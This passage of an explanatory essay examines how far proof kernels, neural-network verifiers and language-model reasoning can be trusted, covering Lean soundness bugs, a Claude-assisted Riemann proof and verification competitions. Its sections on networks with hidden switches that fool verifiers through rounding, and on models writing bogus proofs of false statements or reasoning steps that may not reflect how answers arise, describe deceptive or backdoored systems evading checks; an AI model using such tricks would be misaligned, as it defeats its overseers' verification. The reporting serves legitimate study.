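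Kernels with different code can still share software. Lean4lean is written in Lean, so it uses Lean's runtime. Lean also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and older versions of GMP had bugs that could lead to unsound results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used one of these versions until August 2026. Kernels that don't use GMP would catch such errors. However, every kernel that reads an exported proof depends on the exporter. If the exporter writes out the wrong statement, all the kernels may correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

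A kernel can miss its own mistake if it repeats that mistake during checking. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves an attack based on the order of comparisons. Affected versions of Lean's kernel accepted a broken rule because they checked it by generating it again, which produced the same broken rule. Kernels that generated the rule independently rejected the broken one.

### Better tests, smaller kernels and proofs

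The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of tests for kernels. One of them, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, comes from the Collatz case. Of the 19 programs in its results, 15 reject the faulty proof, including the current versions of Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. An older version of Lean's kernel accepts it, as does a program that reads the file without checking it. The other two give no verdict.

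Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* lists the proof checker's results on 277 tests in late November 2026. Nanoda rejected all 97 faulty proofs and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones. The other 30 tests have no required answer. The perfect score on faulty proofs is slightly generous because the Arena counts some crashes as rejections. Most of the tests take a few milliseconds, so developers can run them after every change.

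These tests are good at preventing old mistakes from recurring, and they help new kernels avoid them. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* catches a kernel that compares the rules in a file with themselves instead of with rules it derived independently. But tests for known errors can't show how many unknown ones remain. Before August, nanoda could have passed every existing test and still accepted the false proof that Selsam reported.

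Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. He was careful not to gloat, since Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. The title refers to a difference in design. Isabelle/HOL's kernel does not treat inductive types specially. A separate program constructs them from simpler notions, and the kernel checks every step. If that program makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the construction, and the user gets an error message instead of a false theorem.

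Moving inductive types out of Lean's kernel would have prevented several of the 2026 bugs from becoming dangerous. However, the kernel computes directly with inductive types while it compares expressions, and replacing each such computation with a chain of basic steps would make many proofs longer and slower to check. A change this large would also be hard to make in a system with millions of lines of existing proofs, and it would not help with errors in the code that remains, such as the faulty comparison shortcut.

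Researchers have also tried to prove kernels correct. Lean4lean is part of a project that defines Lean's logic formally and proves facts about the kernel in Lean itself. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. The work has exposed one soundness bug, but the proofs cover only parts of the kernel, and evidently not the part that the Collatz exploit used. A similar project for Rocq, called MetaRocq, has gone further and verified a complete type checker for a large part of Rocq's logic. This work also showed that the official checker was incomplete in one respect, which the developers fixed in version 8.14.

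### A proof that rests on kernels

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he admitted the code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles".

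Since nobody could check so much code by reading it, confidence in the result depended on a few narrower questions. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four to ask of any proof "verified in Lean", which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* applies to this one:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
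3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

People can answer the first question by reading. The proof uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line and which Alpöge didn't write. People need programs to answer the others. The fourth is the hardest, because the false refutation of Collatz would have passed the first three.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a check of the proof at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted them, and the theorems used only the three standard axioms, which rules out a trick like the one with compiled code. A second checker, Nanoda, then accepted the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, which is built on the same family of models that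 found the proof, but he published the scripts so that others could repeat the checks.

On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative declared "full confidence" in the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they checked it with several kernels, including con-leche and con-ron, whose developers have formally proved that these two kernels can't accept an incorrect proof. The organisations ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, so a malicious program in the original files could not interfere.

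Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all of them accepted it after five hours. He had to run comparator without its usual sandbox, but Andrew Sutherland at MIT ran the test with one and got the same result. This is much stronger evidence than there was for the false refutation of Collatz, which had passed only one kernel and an outdated copy of another. But the six checks are not fully independent, because two of them use Lean's own kernel with different settings and lean4lean contains code ported from it.

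By early December 2026, no one had reported an error in the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its US$1 million prize for a solution. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. Rubinstein has begun a readable account, written with help from AI models, but the 265-page draft still relies on 13 statements that it does not prove. For now, people who believe the result do so mainly because they trust the kernels.

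### What a kernel cannot prove about itself

If a proof can show that a kernel is correct, it might seem possible to settle the matter by having Lean prove that Lean is sound. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, rules this out. Let T be a system of logic whose proofs a program can check and which includes basic arithmetic. Let Con(T) be the statement that T has no proof of False. The theorem states that if T is consistent, T can't prove Con(T). In outline, the argument runs as follows:

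1. Gödel constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when T has no proof of G.
2. Suppose T did prove G. A program could check that proof, and T can prove the result of any such check. T would then prove that G has a proof, which means that G is false. T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
3. T is strong enough to carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if Con(T), then G".
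4. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G. By step 2, a consistent T can't do that.

If a kernel accepts every valid proof in Lean's logic, then a proof in Lean, with no extra assumptions, that the kernel never accepts a proof of False would also prove the logic's consistency within the logic itself. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the logic would then be inconsistent. Such a proof would not be reassuring anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

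Researchers can still prove the weaker claim that a kernel accepts only what the rules of its logic allow. The kernel is then sound if the logic is. MetaRocq does this for Rocq, but it assumes without proof that computations in Rocq's logic always finish, which implies that the logic is consistent. Researchers can also prove a logic consistent in a stronger system. Lean's logic, for example, is known to be consistent if ordinary set theory stays consistent when we add the assumption that certain extremely large sets exist. But the stronger system can't prove its own consistency either, and moving to a still stronger one repeats the problem.

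The guarantees for con-leche and con-ron have the same limit. If they cover all of Lean's logic and rule out every proof of False, they must rest on an assumption that this logic can't prove. Users also have to trust the compiler, the computer and the program that checked the guarantees.

The Lean bugs described here were programming errors, not consequences of Gödel's limit, and a complete proof that the software follows its specification would have exposed them. Even with such a proof, we would still have to assume that the logic itself is consistent. Mathematicians have worked with the large sets behind Lean's logic for decades without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence of consistency but, like passing tests, not a proof of it.

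## Verifiers for neural networks

A neural network computes its answers from thousands or millions of learned numbers called weights, and it contains no rules that a person could inspect. Tests show only how it behaves on the inputs that someone tried. A neural-network verifier instead tries to prove a statement about every input in some range. Usually the statement is that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer. A network is robust at an input x, up to a distance ε, if

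for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x)

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. A counterexample is an x′ within the allowed distance of x that the network puts in a different class. A report of "safe" means that no counterexample exists, and like a solver's "unsatisfiable", it gives the user nothing to check. Even a correct "safe" doesn't mean that the class is right, because the network can give the same wrong answer for every input within that distance.

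### Bounds for a network with two neurons

Suppose a hospital's network reads one blood-test result x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and marks the sample as urgent or routine. It has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0:

- a = max(0, 2x − 0.5)
- b = max(0, 0.5 − x)

The network marks the sample as urgent if the margin m = 0.69 − a + b is above 0. For x = 0.5, a is 0.5 and b is 0, so m is 0.19 and the sample is urgent. The hospital wants to know whether every result within 0.1 of this one is also urgent. A simple verifier calculates limits for each quantity in turn:

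1. x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. 2x − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does a.
3. 0.5 − x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so b lies between 0 and 0.1.
4. m is lowest when a is high and b is low, so it is at least 0.69 − 0.7 + 0 = −0.01.

The lower limit is not above 0, so the verifier can't report "safe". This is correct, because at x = 0.6 the margin is −0.01 and the network marks the sample as routine. If a bug in step 2 gave 0.68 as the upper limit for a, step 4 would give 0.01 and the verifier would wrongly report "safe".

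Limits that are too wide can't cause this error, but they can prevent a proof. If the margin were 0.75 − a − b, step 4 would give a lower limit of 0.75 − 0.7 − 0.1 = −0.05, although the true margin never falls below 0.05. The limit is too low because it combines the highest a, which occurs at x = 0.6, with the highest b, which occurs at x = 0.4. Many verifiers then split the range and try again on each part, a method called branch and bound. Between 0.4 and 0.5, the lower limit is 0.75 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.15. Between 0.5 and 0.6, it is 0.75 − 0.7 − 0 = 0.05. Both are above 0, so the network is safe.

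Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may find neither. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, turns the whole verification question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a solver.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

Most verifiers reason as if the network calculated with exact real numbers. The program that the hospital runs uses floating-point numbers. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. The order of a calculation then matters:

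- (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0
- 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

In real arithmetic both results are 1. A valid proof about the real-number network can therefore fail to hold for the program, which may add the same numbers in a different order on different hardware. Rounding inside the verifier is a second source of error.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such failures in networks that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. They ran each network with five versions of the underlying code, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. For each image, they adjusted the brightness until MIPVerify only just reported that the network was robust. They then searched the permitted range for an image that the running program put in a different class. They tested 32 images from each collection with all five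 versions and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. One version, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of these.

The 82 cases don't show how often MIPVerify is wrong in ordinary use, because Jia and Rinard chose brightness levels at which its claim was barely true. Looser bounds gave some protection, as CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the adjusted ones. However, when Jia and Rinard designed a network, CROWN wrongly reported that the network was robust, and they found counterexamples for all five versions of the code.

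### A supplier who wants to pass

The result for CROWN matters when the supplier of a network has a reason to mislead the person checking it. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) studied this situation in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* by building a small network whose output depends on a cancellation like the one above, so that rounding in the verifier hides part of the network's behaviour. They tested MIPVerify with three optimisation solvers, and all three missed the counterexamples with every setting they tried.

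They then used this small network as a hidden switch inside a larger one that recognises digits. A slight change to one corner pixel turns the switch on, and the network then outputs the digit after the one it would otherwise have given. This change is within the permitted distance for every test image, so the network isn't robust on any of them. MIPVerify reported counterexamples for only 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the original network. An authority that relied on such reports to certify networks would have approved this one.

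Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification can serve as a defence. Ordinary networks tolerate this well, and the digit network's accuracy stayed the same with relative changes of up to one part in a billion. About half the time, such a change turns the switch off permanently. In a case where the switch still worked, MIPVerify now found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. The defence is aimed at this trick, and the researchers expect that other tricks are possible.

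Even if a verifier accounts for its own rounding and calculates its bounds correctly, a supplier can design a network that matches its real-number version in most settings but reverses its answers on one kind of hardware or software.

### Do real-number proofs rule out most failures?

Someone who relies on these verifiers could reply that rounding errors are tiny, so a proof about real numbers still rules out most failures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It calculates in exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input changes, and it certifies an input if

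m > L × ε

In the hospital's first network, the margin changes by at most 3 for each unit of x, so L is 3. At x = 0.5 the margin is 0.19. The certifier would accept a distance of 0.05, since 3 × 0.05 is 0.15, which is less than 0.19. It would reject a distance of 0.1, since 3 × 0.1 is 0.3. The true margin at a distance of 0.05 is at least 0.09, so the certificate has some slack to absorb rounding errors.

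Murray's results for three normally trained networks support the reply. False certificates existed, but only for distances of about 0.000002 or less, while the standard distances for these networks are between 0.141 and 0.3. At the standard distances, a search of the certified test images found no counterexamples.

Murray then altered the networks so that the changes cancelled out in real arithmetic but greatly magnified the rounding errors. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The search now found counterexamples to 24 of these certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates (2.5%) on a network for pictures of clothing and 370 (7.9%) on one for small photographs. These are minimum figures, because the search can miss counterexamples.

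The reply is therefore reasonable for a network that an organisation has trained itself, if the margins are much larger than the rounding errors. It fails for a network from an untrusted supplier, and the certifier can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't check rounding. The reply is also weaker for programs that use fewer digits to save time and memory. When Murray ran the normally trained networks with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, counterexamples appeared at distances between about 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than before.

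A user might try to leave room for rounding error by verifying a distance of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown that the error is smaller than the allowance, and a supplier can make the error larger.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs, which are hard to find because the correct answer is often unknown. If one verifier reports "safe" and no other can prove or refute the claim, testers can't tell whether it is right. This happened in 2023 at VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The verifier Marabou reported "safe" for every case in a set where no participant had found a counterexample. The organisers later found that these results were unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

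Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created tests with a known answer by training networks to contain counterexamples. They worked as follows:

1. They generated random inputs and gave each a correct class.
2. For half of the inputs, they chose a second point near the edge of the permitted range and gave it the wrong class.
3. They trained the network to give the wrong class at the chosen point and the correct class at other points in the range. During training, an attack program repeatedly searched for further errors, and the network learned to correct them.
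4. They ran stronger attacks on the finished network and discarded any planted counterexample if the attacks found one in its range.

The last step matters because many verifiers run a quick attack before attempting a proof. If the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier never runs the code the test is meant to check. The other half of the inputs had no planted counterexample, so developers could not assume that "safe" was always wrong.

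This produced 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on them and found false "safe" reports from three:

| Verifier | False "safe" reports | Kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | Average pooling |
| Marabou (2023 version) | 29 | Tanh neurons and vision transformers |
| Marabou (2024 version) | 0 | None |
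| PyRAT | 0 | None |

The figures for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for one of their two splitting methods. With the other, α,β-CROWN made seven false reports and NeuralSAT made four. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou could not run the vision transformers. They also failed to decide most of the other cases within the 100-second limit, so the absence of false reports from them is weak evidence of soundness.

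α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a software library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the numbers inside it with their average. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so it calculated wrong limits when successive windows overlapped. Differential testing of these two verifiers could easily have missed the bug, since both would have reported "safe".

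After Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases, auto_LiRPA's developers fixed the library, and both verifiers incorporated the fix. Marabou's developers suspected that the problem came from its connection to the optimisation solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

VNN-COMP later adopted tests of this kind. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in that year's set had a counterexample, so any "safe" report probably meant a bug.

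### Wrong verdicts at VNN-COMP

In the 2026 competition, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list incorrect results for eight of the 13 verifiers in the main track:

| Verifier | Correct results | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
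|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

These figures also include cases where a verifier claimed that a counterexample existed but did not supply one, so they don't show how many "safe" reports were false. Agate, an unfinished project, received no credit for any counterexample, which suggests that missing counterexamples explain many of its 955 incorrect results. Vibecheck, which came second overall, had no incorrect results, although its developer describes it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote much of the code.

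The count can also miss errors. When verifiers disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, so a false "safe" report is not penalised if nobody finds the counterexample. The organisers plan to explore judging results against known answers where they exist. One set of tests already makes this possible because its networks are built from 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas, and each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable.

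Rounding makes even a counterexample hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the limits, so one verifier could prove a network safe while another supplied an accepted counterexample, and both would be correct under the rules. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers ran the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output met the conditions only to within 0.0001, the verifier that supplied the counterexample received full points, but the result didn't count against verifiers that had reported "safe". Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

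Developers can find some bugs without knowing the right answer. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that each neuron's value lies within the calculated limits. In the hospital's example, a run with x = 0.6 exposes the bug because it gives a = 0.7, which is above the faulty limit of 0.68, but a run with x = 0.5 would not.

### Safer arithmetic and what it costs

A verifier can avoid false "safe" reports caused by its own rounding if it rounds its limits outward, as the verified code for value iteration does. For the result to hold for the deployed network too, the limits must also allow for rounding in the program that runs the network. This widens the limits, so the verifier certifies fewer inputs.

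The number of certificates lost depends on the method. ERAN, a verifier that accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks that Murray tested with 32-bit numbers. Murray's own method keeps the Lipschitz check but requires a larger margin to cover the greatest possible rounding error in the permitted range. It took milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the earlier search had refuted. It lost few certificates on most networks and more on the photograph network, where measurements made before deployment recovered most of the loss. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program is Python code that nobody has formally verified, so it remains in the trusted base.

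Such guarantees hold only for programs whose rounding fits the verifier's assumptions. Jia and Rinard warn that a faster method of calculation or a shorter number format can invalidate the guarantees, and they recommend that developers state exactly which programs the results cover.

Verifying the exact floating-point program would avoid the extra margin. SMT solvers can in principle represent every rounding step, but doing so is too slow for networks that perform millions of operations. The proof would also apply to only one order of operations. Zombori and colleagues point out that parallel hardware may add numbers in any of a huge number of orders, and the verifier would have to cover them all.

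Another solution is to change the network so that rounding errors can't affect its answers. Suppose every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always less than 0.005. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 then recovers the exact result, whatever order the computer performed the operations in. This requires coarser weights and intermediate values. Jia and Rinard note that researchers know much less about training and verifying such networks robustly than about ordinary ones.

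### Proofs of network safety

A verifier can also write a certificate. The hospital's second network, with the margin 0.75 − a − b, has a short one. For a counterexample, a + b would have to be at least 0.75. Throughout the range, 2x − 0.5 is positive, so a = 2x − 0.5. The certificate splits the range into two cases:

1. If x is at least 0.5, then b = 0. The counterexample would need 2x − 0.5 ≥ 0.75, so x would be at least 0.625. But x is at most 0.6.
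2. If x is at most 0.5, then b = 0.5 − x, and a + b is equal to x. The counterexample would need x ≥ 0.75, but in this case x is at most 0.5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole range and that the inequalities in each case cannot all hold together. For each case the certificate can supply multipliers, as certificates for linear arithmetic do, and a separately verified checker can confirm them with exact fractions. It would reject a wrong limit such as 0.68, because no valid multipliers would justify it.

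Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to produce such proofs in 2022. Elboher and colleagues followed in 2025 with proofs for verifiers that first simplify the network. In 2026, Duong and colleagues published further work on generating and checking proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of "safe" reports as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

The work grows with the number of cases. Each ReLU neuron that could be either on or off may double that number, so 30 such neurons could require more than a billion cases. Tight bounds usually show in advance whether many of the neurons are on or off, which reduces the number. Developers also have to make each verifier produce proofs, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a method made for one verifier can't test most others.

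A certificate of this kind still describes a network that calculates with real numbers. If its inequalities don't account for the deployed program's rounding errors, a correct checker will also accept a proof for a network with a hidden switch that works only when the computer rounds.

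## Language models as reasoners

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it calculates a probability for every possible option, picks one and adds it to the text. When a model reasons, it writes the steps of the argument as part of this text.

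The programmer of a rule engine can list every kind of step the engine may take and prove that each one preserves truth. Nobody can do this for a language model, because its weights store its knowledge of the world together with what it has learned about drawing conclusions, leaving no separate inference procedure to examine. The program that picks the tokens can work correctly and still produce an invalid argument, because its specification covers token probabilities, not whether conclusions follow from premises. People therefore have to check each argument step by step after the model has written it.

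### Invalid steps, false premises and lucky answers

Suppose a hospital gives a model two true premises about warfarin, a drug that calls for regular blood tests:

1. Every patient who takes warfarin has regular blood tests.
2. Mr Lee has regular blood tests.

The model concludes that Mr Lee takes warfarin. This doesn't follow, since he might have the tests because of diabetes. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The rule engine that put Ben on the ward team made the same mistake.

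If the first line were instead "Every patient with regular blood tests takes warfarin", the conclusion would follow, but the line would be false and the hospital would have to correct it. If Mr Lee does happen to take warfarin, the model has reached the right answer by an invalid step, and a test that marks only final answers will count this as a success. The same step will give a wrong answer for a patient who has regular blood tests only because of diabetes.

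A rule engine that treats "if A then B" as "if B then A" makes the same error every time, so a programmer can find the faulty line and fix it. Language models are less consistent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on proofs in simple formal languages. Models often wrote an invalid step in a proof and then rejected the same step when they saw it alone. A model that passes a test on single inferences can therefore still make the errors covered by that test in a longer argument.

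### How errors add up

If each step is invalid with probability ε, and steps fail independently, the probability that all N steps are valid is

(1 − ε)ᴺ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, every step in a 50-step chain is valid with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 200 steps, the probability is about 13%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses this formula for the chance of a correct final answer. That also assumes the answer is correct only if every step is, although a chain with a wrong step can still reach the right answer by luck.

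Independence is doubtful too, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of all problems, and on the other half each step fails with probability 2%. The average error rate is still 1%, but 68% of 50-step chains are now valid. Errors also lead to further errors. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of a model asked to name the university attended by the author of *The Hobbit*. If it first names Peter Jackson, who directed the films, it will then look for Jackson's university, and each later step will seem sensible. The chain is already invalid after the first error, so the later ones make no difference to its validity. For a given average error rate, more chains are therefore free of errors when the errors are concentrated in the same chains.

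Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a language model's reliability depends on a small number of decision points. In the studies they draw on, only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on text much earlier in the answer, and the rest become more predictable as the text grows. On this view, a long chain of reasoning with few difficult steps can be more reliable than a short one with many.

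Even a modest error rate per step can leave most chains of reasoning with a mistake. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models wrote for recent olympiad-level problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The mathematicians counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so one early mistake could make many later steps count as wrong. Errors typically began after the first few steps.

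Self-correction can make long chains of reasoning more reliable. If a model finds and repairs 80% of its errors before relying on them, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.2%, and 90% of 50-step chains are valid. This assumes that the repairs work and that the model doesn't replace correct steps with wrong ones. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several models, all of which are now old. Every model recovered some of the time, but all except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

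Another method is to have the model solve the problem several times and take the most common answer. This works well when the errors differ between attempts, as Arbuzov and colleagues say they usually do. It makes the answer more reliable, but it doesn't show that any of the chains of reasoning is valid, and it can't remove an error that most attempts share.

### Tests that supply every premise

To separate invalid steps from missing knowledge, researchers give the model every premise it needs. PrOntoQA, a test set from 2022, used invented words so that a model could not rely on facts it already knew. Other researchers looked for content effects, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Consider two arguments:

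- All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. So penguins are birds.
- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly.

The first argument has a true conclusion but is invalid. The second is valid, although its first premise and its conclusion are false. People tend to accept arguments like the first and reject those like the second. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews studies from 2024 and 2025 that found the same tendency in language models, first with arguments of this form and later with arguments that use other rules of logic.

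A 2026 competition included the content effect in its scoring. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that the organisers balanced the competition's 960 arguments across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. A system's score was its accuracy divided by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE measures the content effect. A CE of 1 cuts the score by 41%, so a system that is accurate mainly when the conclusion is believable scores poorly.

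Arkoudas and Batzoglou removed content by using abstract symbols, and a program checked every proof. On one basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder one, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%, although o4-mini reportedly scored 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics contest that marks only final answers. All five are 2025 models. By May 2026 the best models did well on several of the basic tasks, but none had solved the hardest.

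Some researchers test models by asking them to prove false statements. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, takes results from the abstracts of recent papers and alters each one so that it is false if the original is true. A model passes if it points out the problem or says it can't prove the statement. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 38%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Every "proof" of a false statement contains an invalid step or a false premise, so these models produced many faulty arguments. The instruction to prove the statement encouraged this, and faulty arguments would be less common in answers to ordinary questions. But people who use a model for research often ask it to prove a conjecture that may be false.

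### Can models find the errors?

*ProcessBench* (2024), a test with 3,400 cases, gives a model a step-by-step solution and asks it to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Later tests use harder problems, and most score performance on correct and incorrect work separately before combining the two results. Otherwise, a grader that accepts everything would look good whenever most of the work is correct. The scores that Pandit and colleagues report for GPT-4.1 imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only about 14% of wrong ones.

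The most recent comparison comes from Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*. All scores are out of 100:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (earliest error) | 84.9 | 84.5 | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| Hard2Verify (whole solution) | 83.1 | 81.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| IMO-GradingBench (whole proof) | 80.7 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 83.2 |
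| PRMBench (earliest error) | 48.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 | 47.1 |
| LeanPRM-Bench (every step) | 71.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 | 75.3 |

The table does not cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Scores on Hard2Verify have not clearly risen since 2025, when GPT-5 scored 89.7 on the same measure, though with different instructions. Some of the remaining errors may be in the tests. On the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench, all four models' labels differed from the official ones, so either those proofs are hard or the official labels are wrong.

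Proof writing has improved much faster. The best model available before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 contest. A panel of models marked the 2026 proofs, and people then reviewed every mark. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Of the five models tested, only Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems both in its maker's software and in AutoFyn's. Three past medallists reviewed marks that other models had given. The report compares AutoFyn's own product with its rivals, but Claude Fable 5's perfect score does not depend on that product.

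Whether models can replace expert graders depends partly on the proofs being graded. On the 2026 USA olympiad, GPT-5.4's marks almost matched the final ones. The other model graders were too generous. The final score for Claude Opus 4.6's proofs was 47%, but Opus itself gave them 59% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them 66%. The human reviewers were correcting existing marks, so GPT-5.4's agreement with the final marks may be closer than it would be in a blind test.

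Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, found less agreement when they planted the errors themselves. They took correct solutions to the 2025 problems, chose a target mark between 0 and 7 for each, and introduced subtle mistakes to match. Two experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. None of the 20 models agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

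### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A grader sees only the steps the model writes, which may not be the process that led to the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this on 16 models by removing one written step at a time and checking whether the answer changed. Removing a step changed the answer less than 18% of the time for general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, but for o4-mini it did so 74% to 88% of the time on five of the six tasks.

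A model may give the same answer after a written step is removed because it recomputed the missing part, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the step. Many of the questions were also easy enough to answer without any written steps.

If every written step is valid and the premises are true, the conclusion is true however the model reached it. The hidden process matters when someone uses the written reasoning to predict what the model will do next. A model might give a valid argument about Mr Lee but reach its conclusion by the backward step, and it would then be wrong about the next patient.

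### Training a step grader

One remedy is to train a separate model to find invalid steps, but this requires many correctly labeled steps. Having people label them is very expensive. A cheaper method is to label a step as good if it tends to lead to the right final answer, but this would reward the invalid step about Mr Lee whenever he happened to take warfarin. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a grader trained on automatic guesses of this general kind did very badly on ProcessBench.

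Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to produce the labels:

1. A model writes a proof in which each step appears twice, once in ordinary language and once in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, so it can't repair its mistakes.
2. Lean checks the formal steps in order. Those before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and everything after it count as incorrect.
3. A second model decides whether the first failure was a mathematical error or only a problem with the Lean code, and the researchers discard proofs with the second kind.
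4. A smaller model learns to predict the labels from the ordinary-language steps alone.

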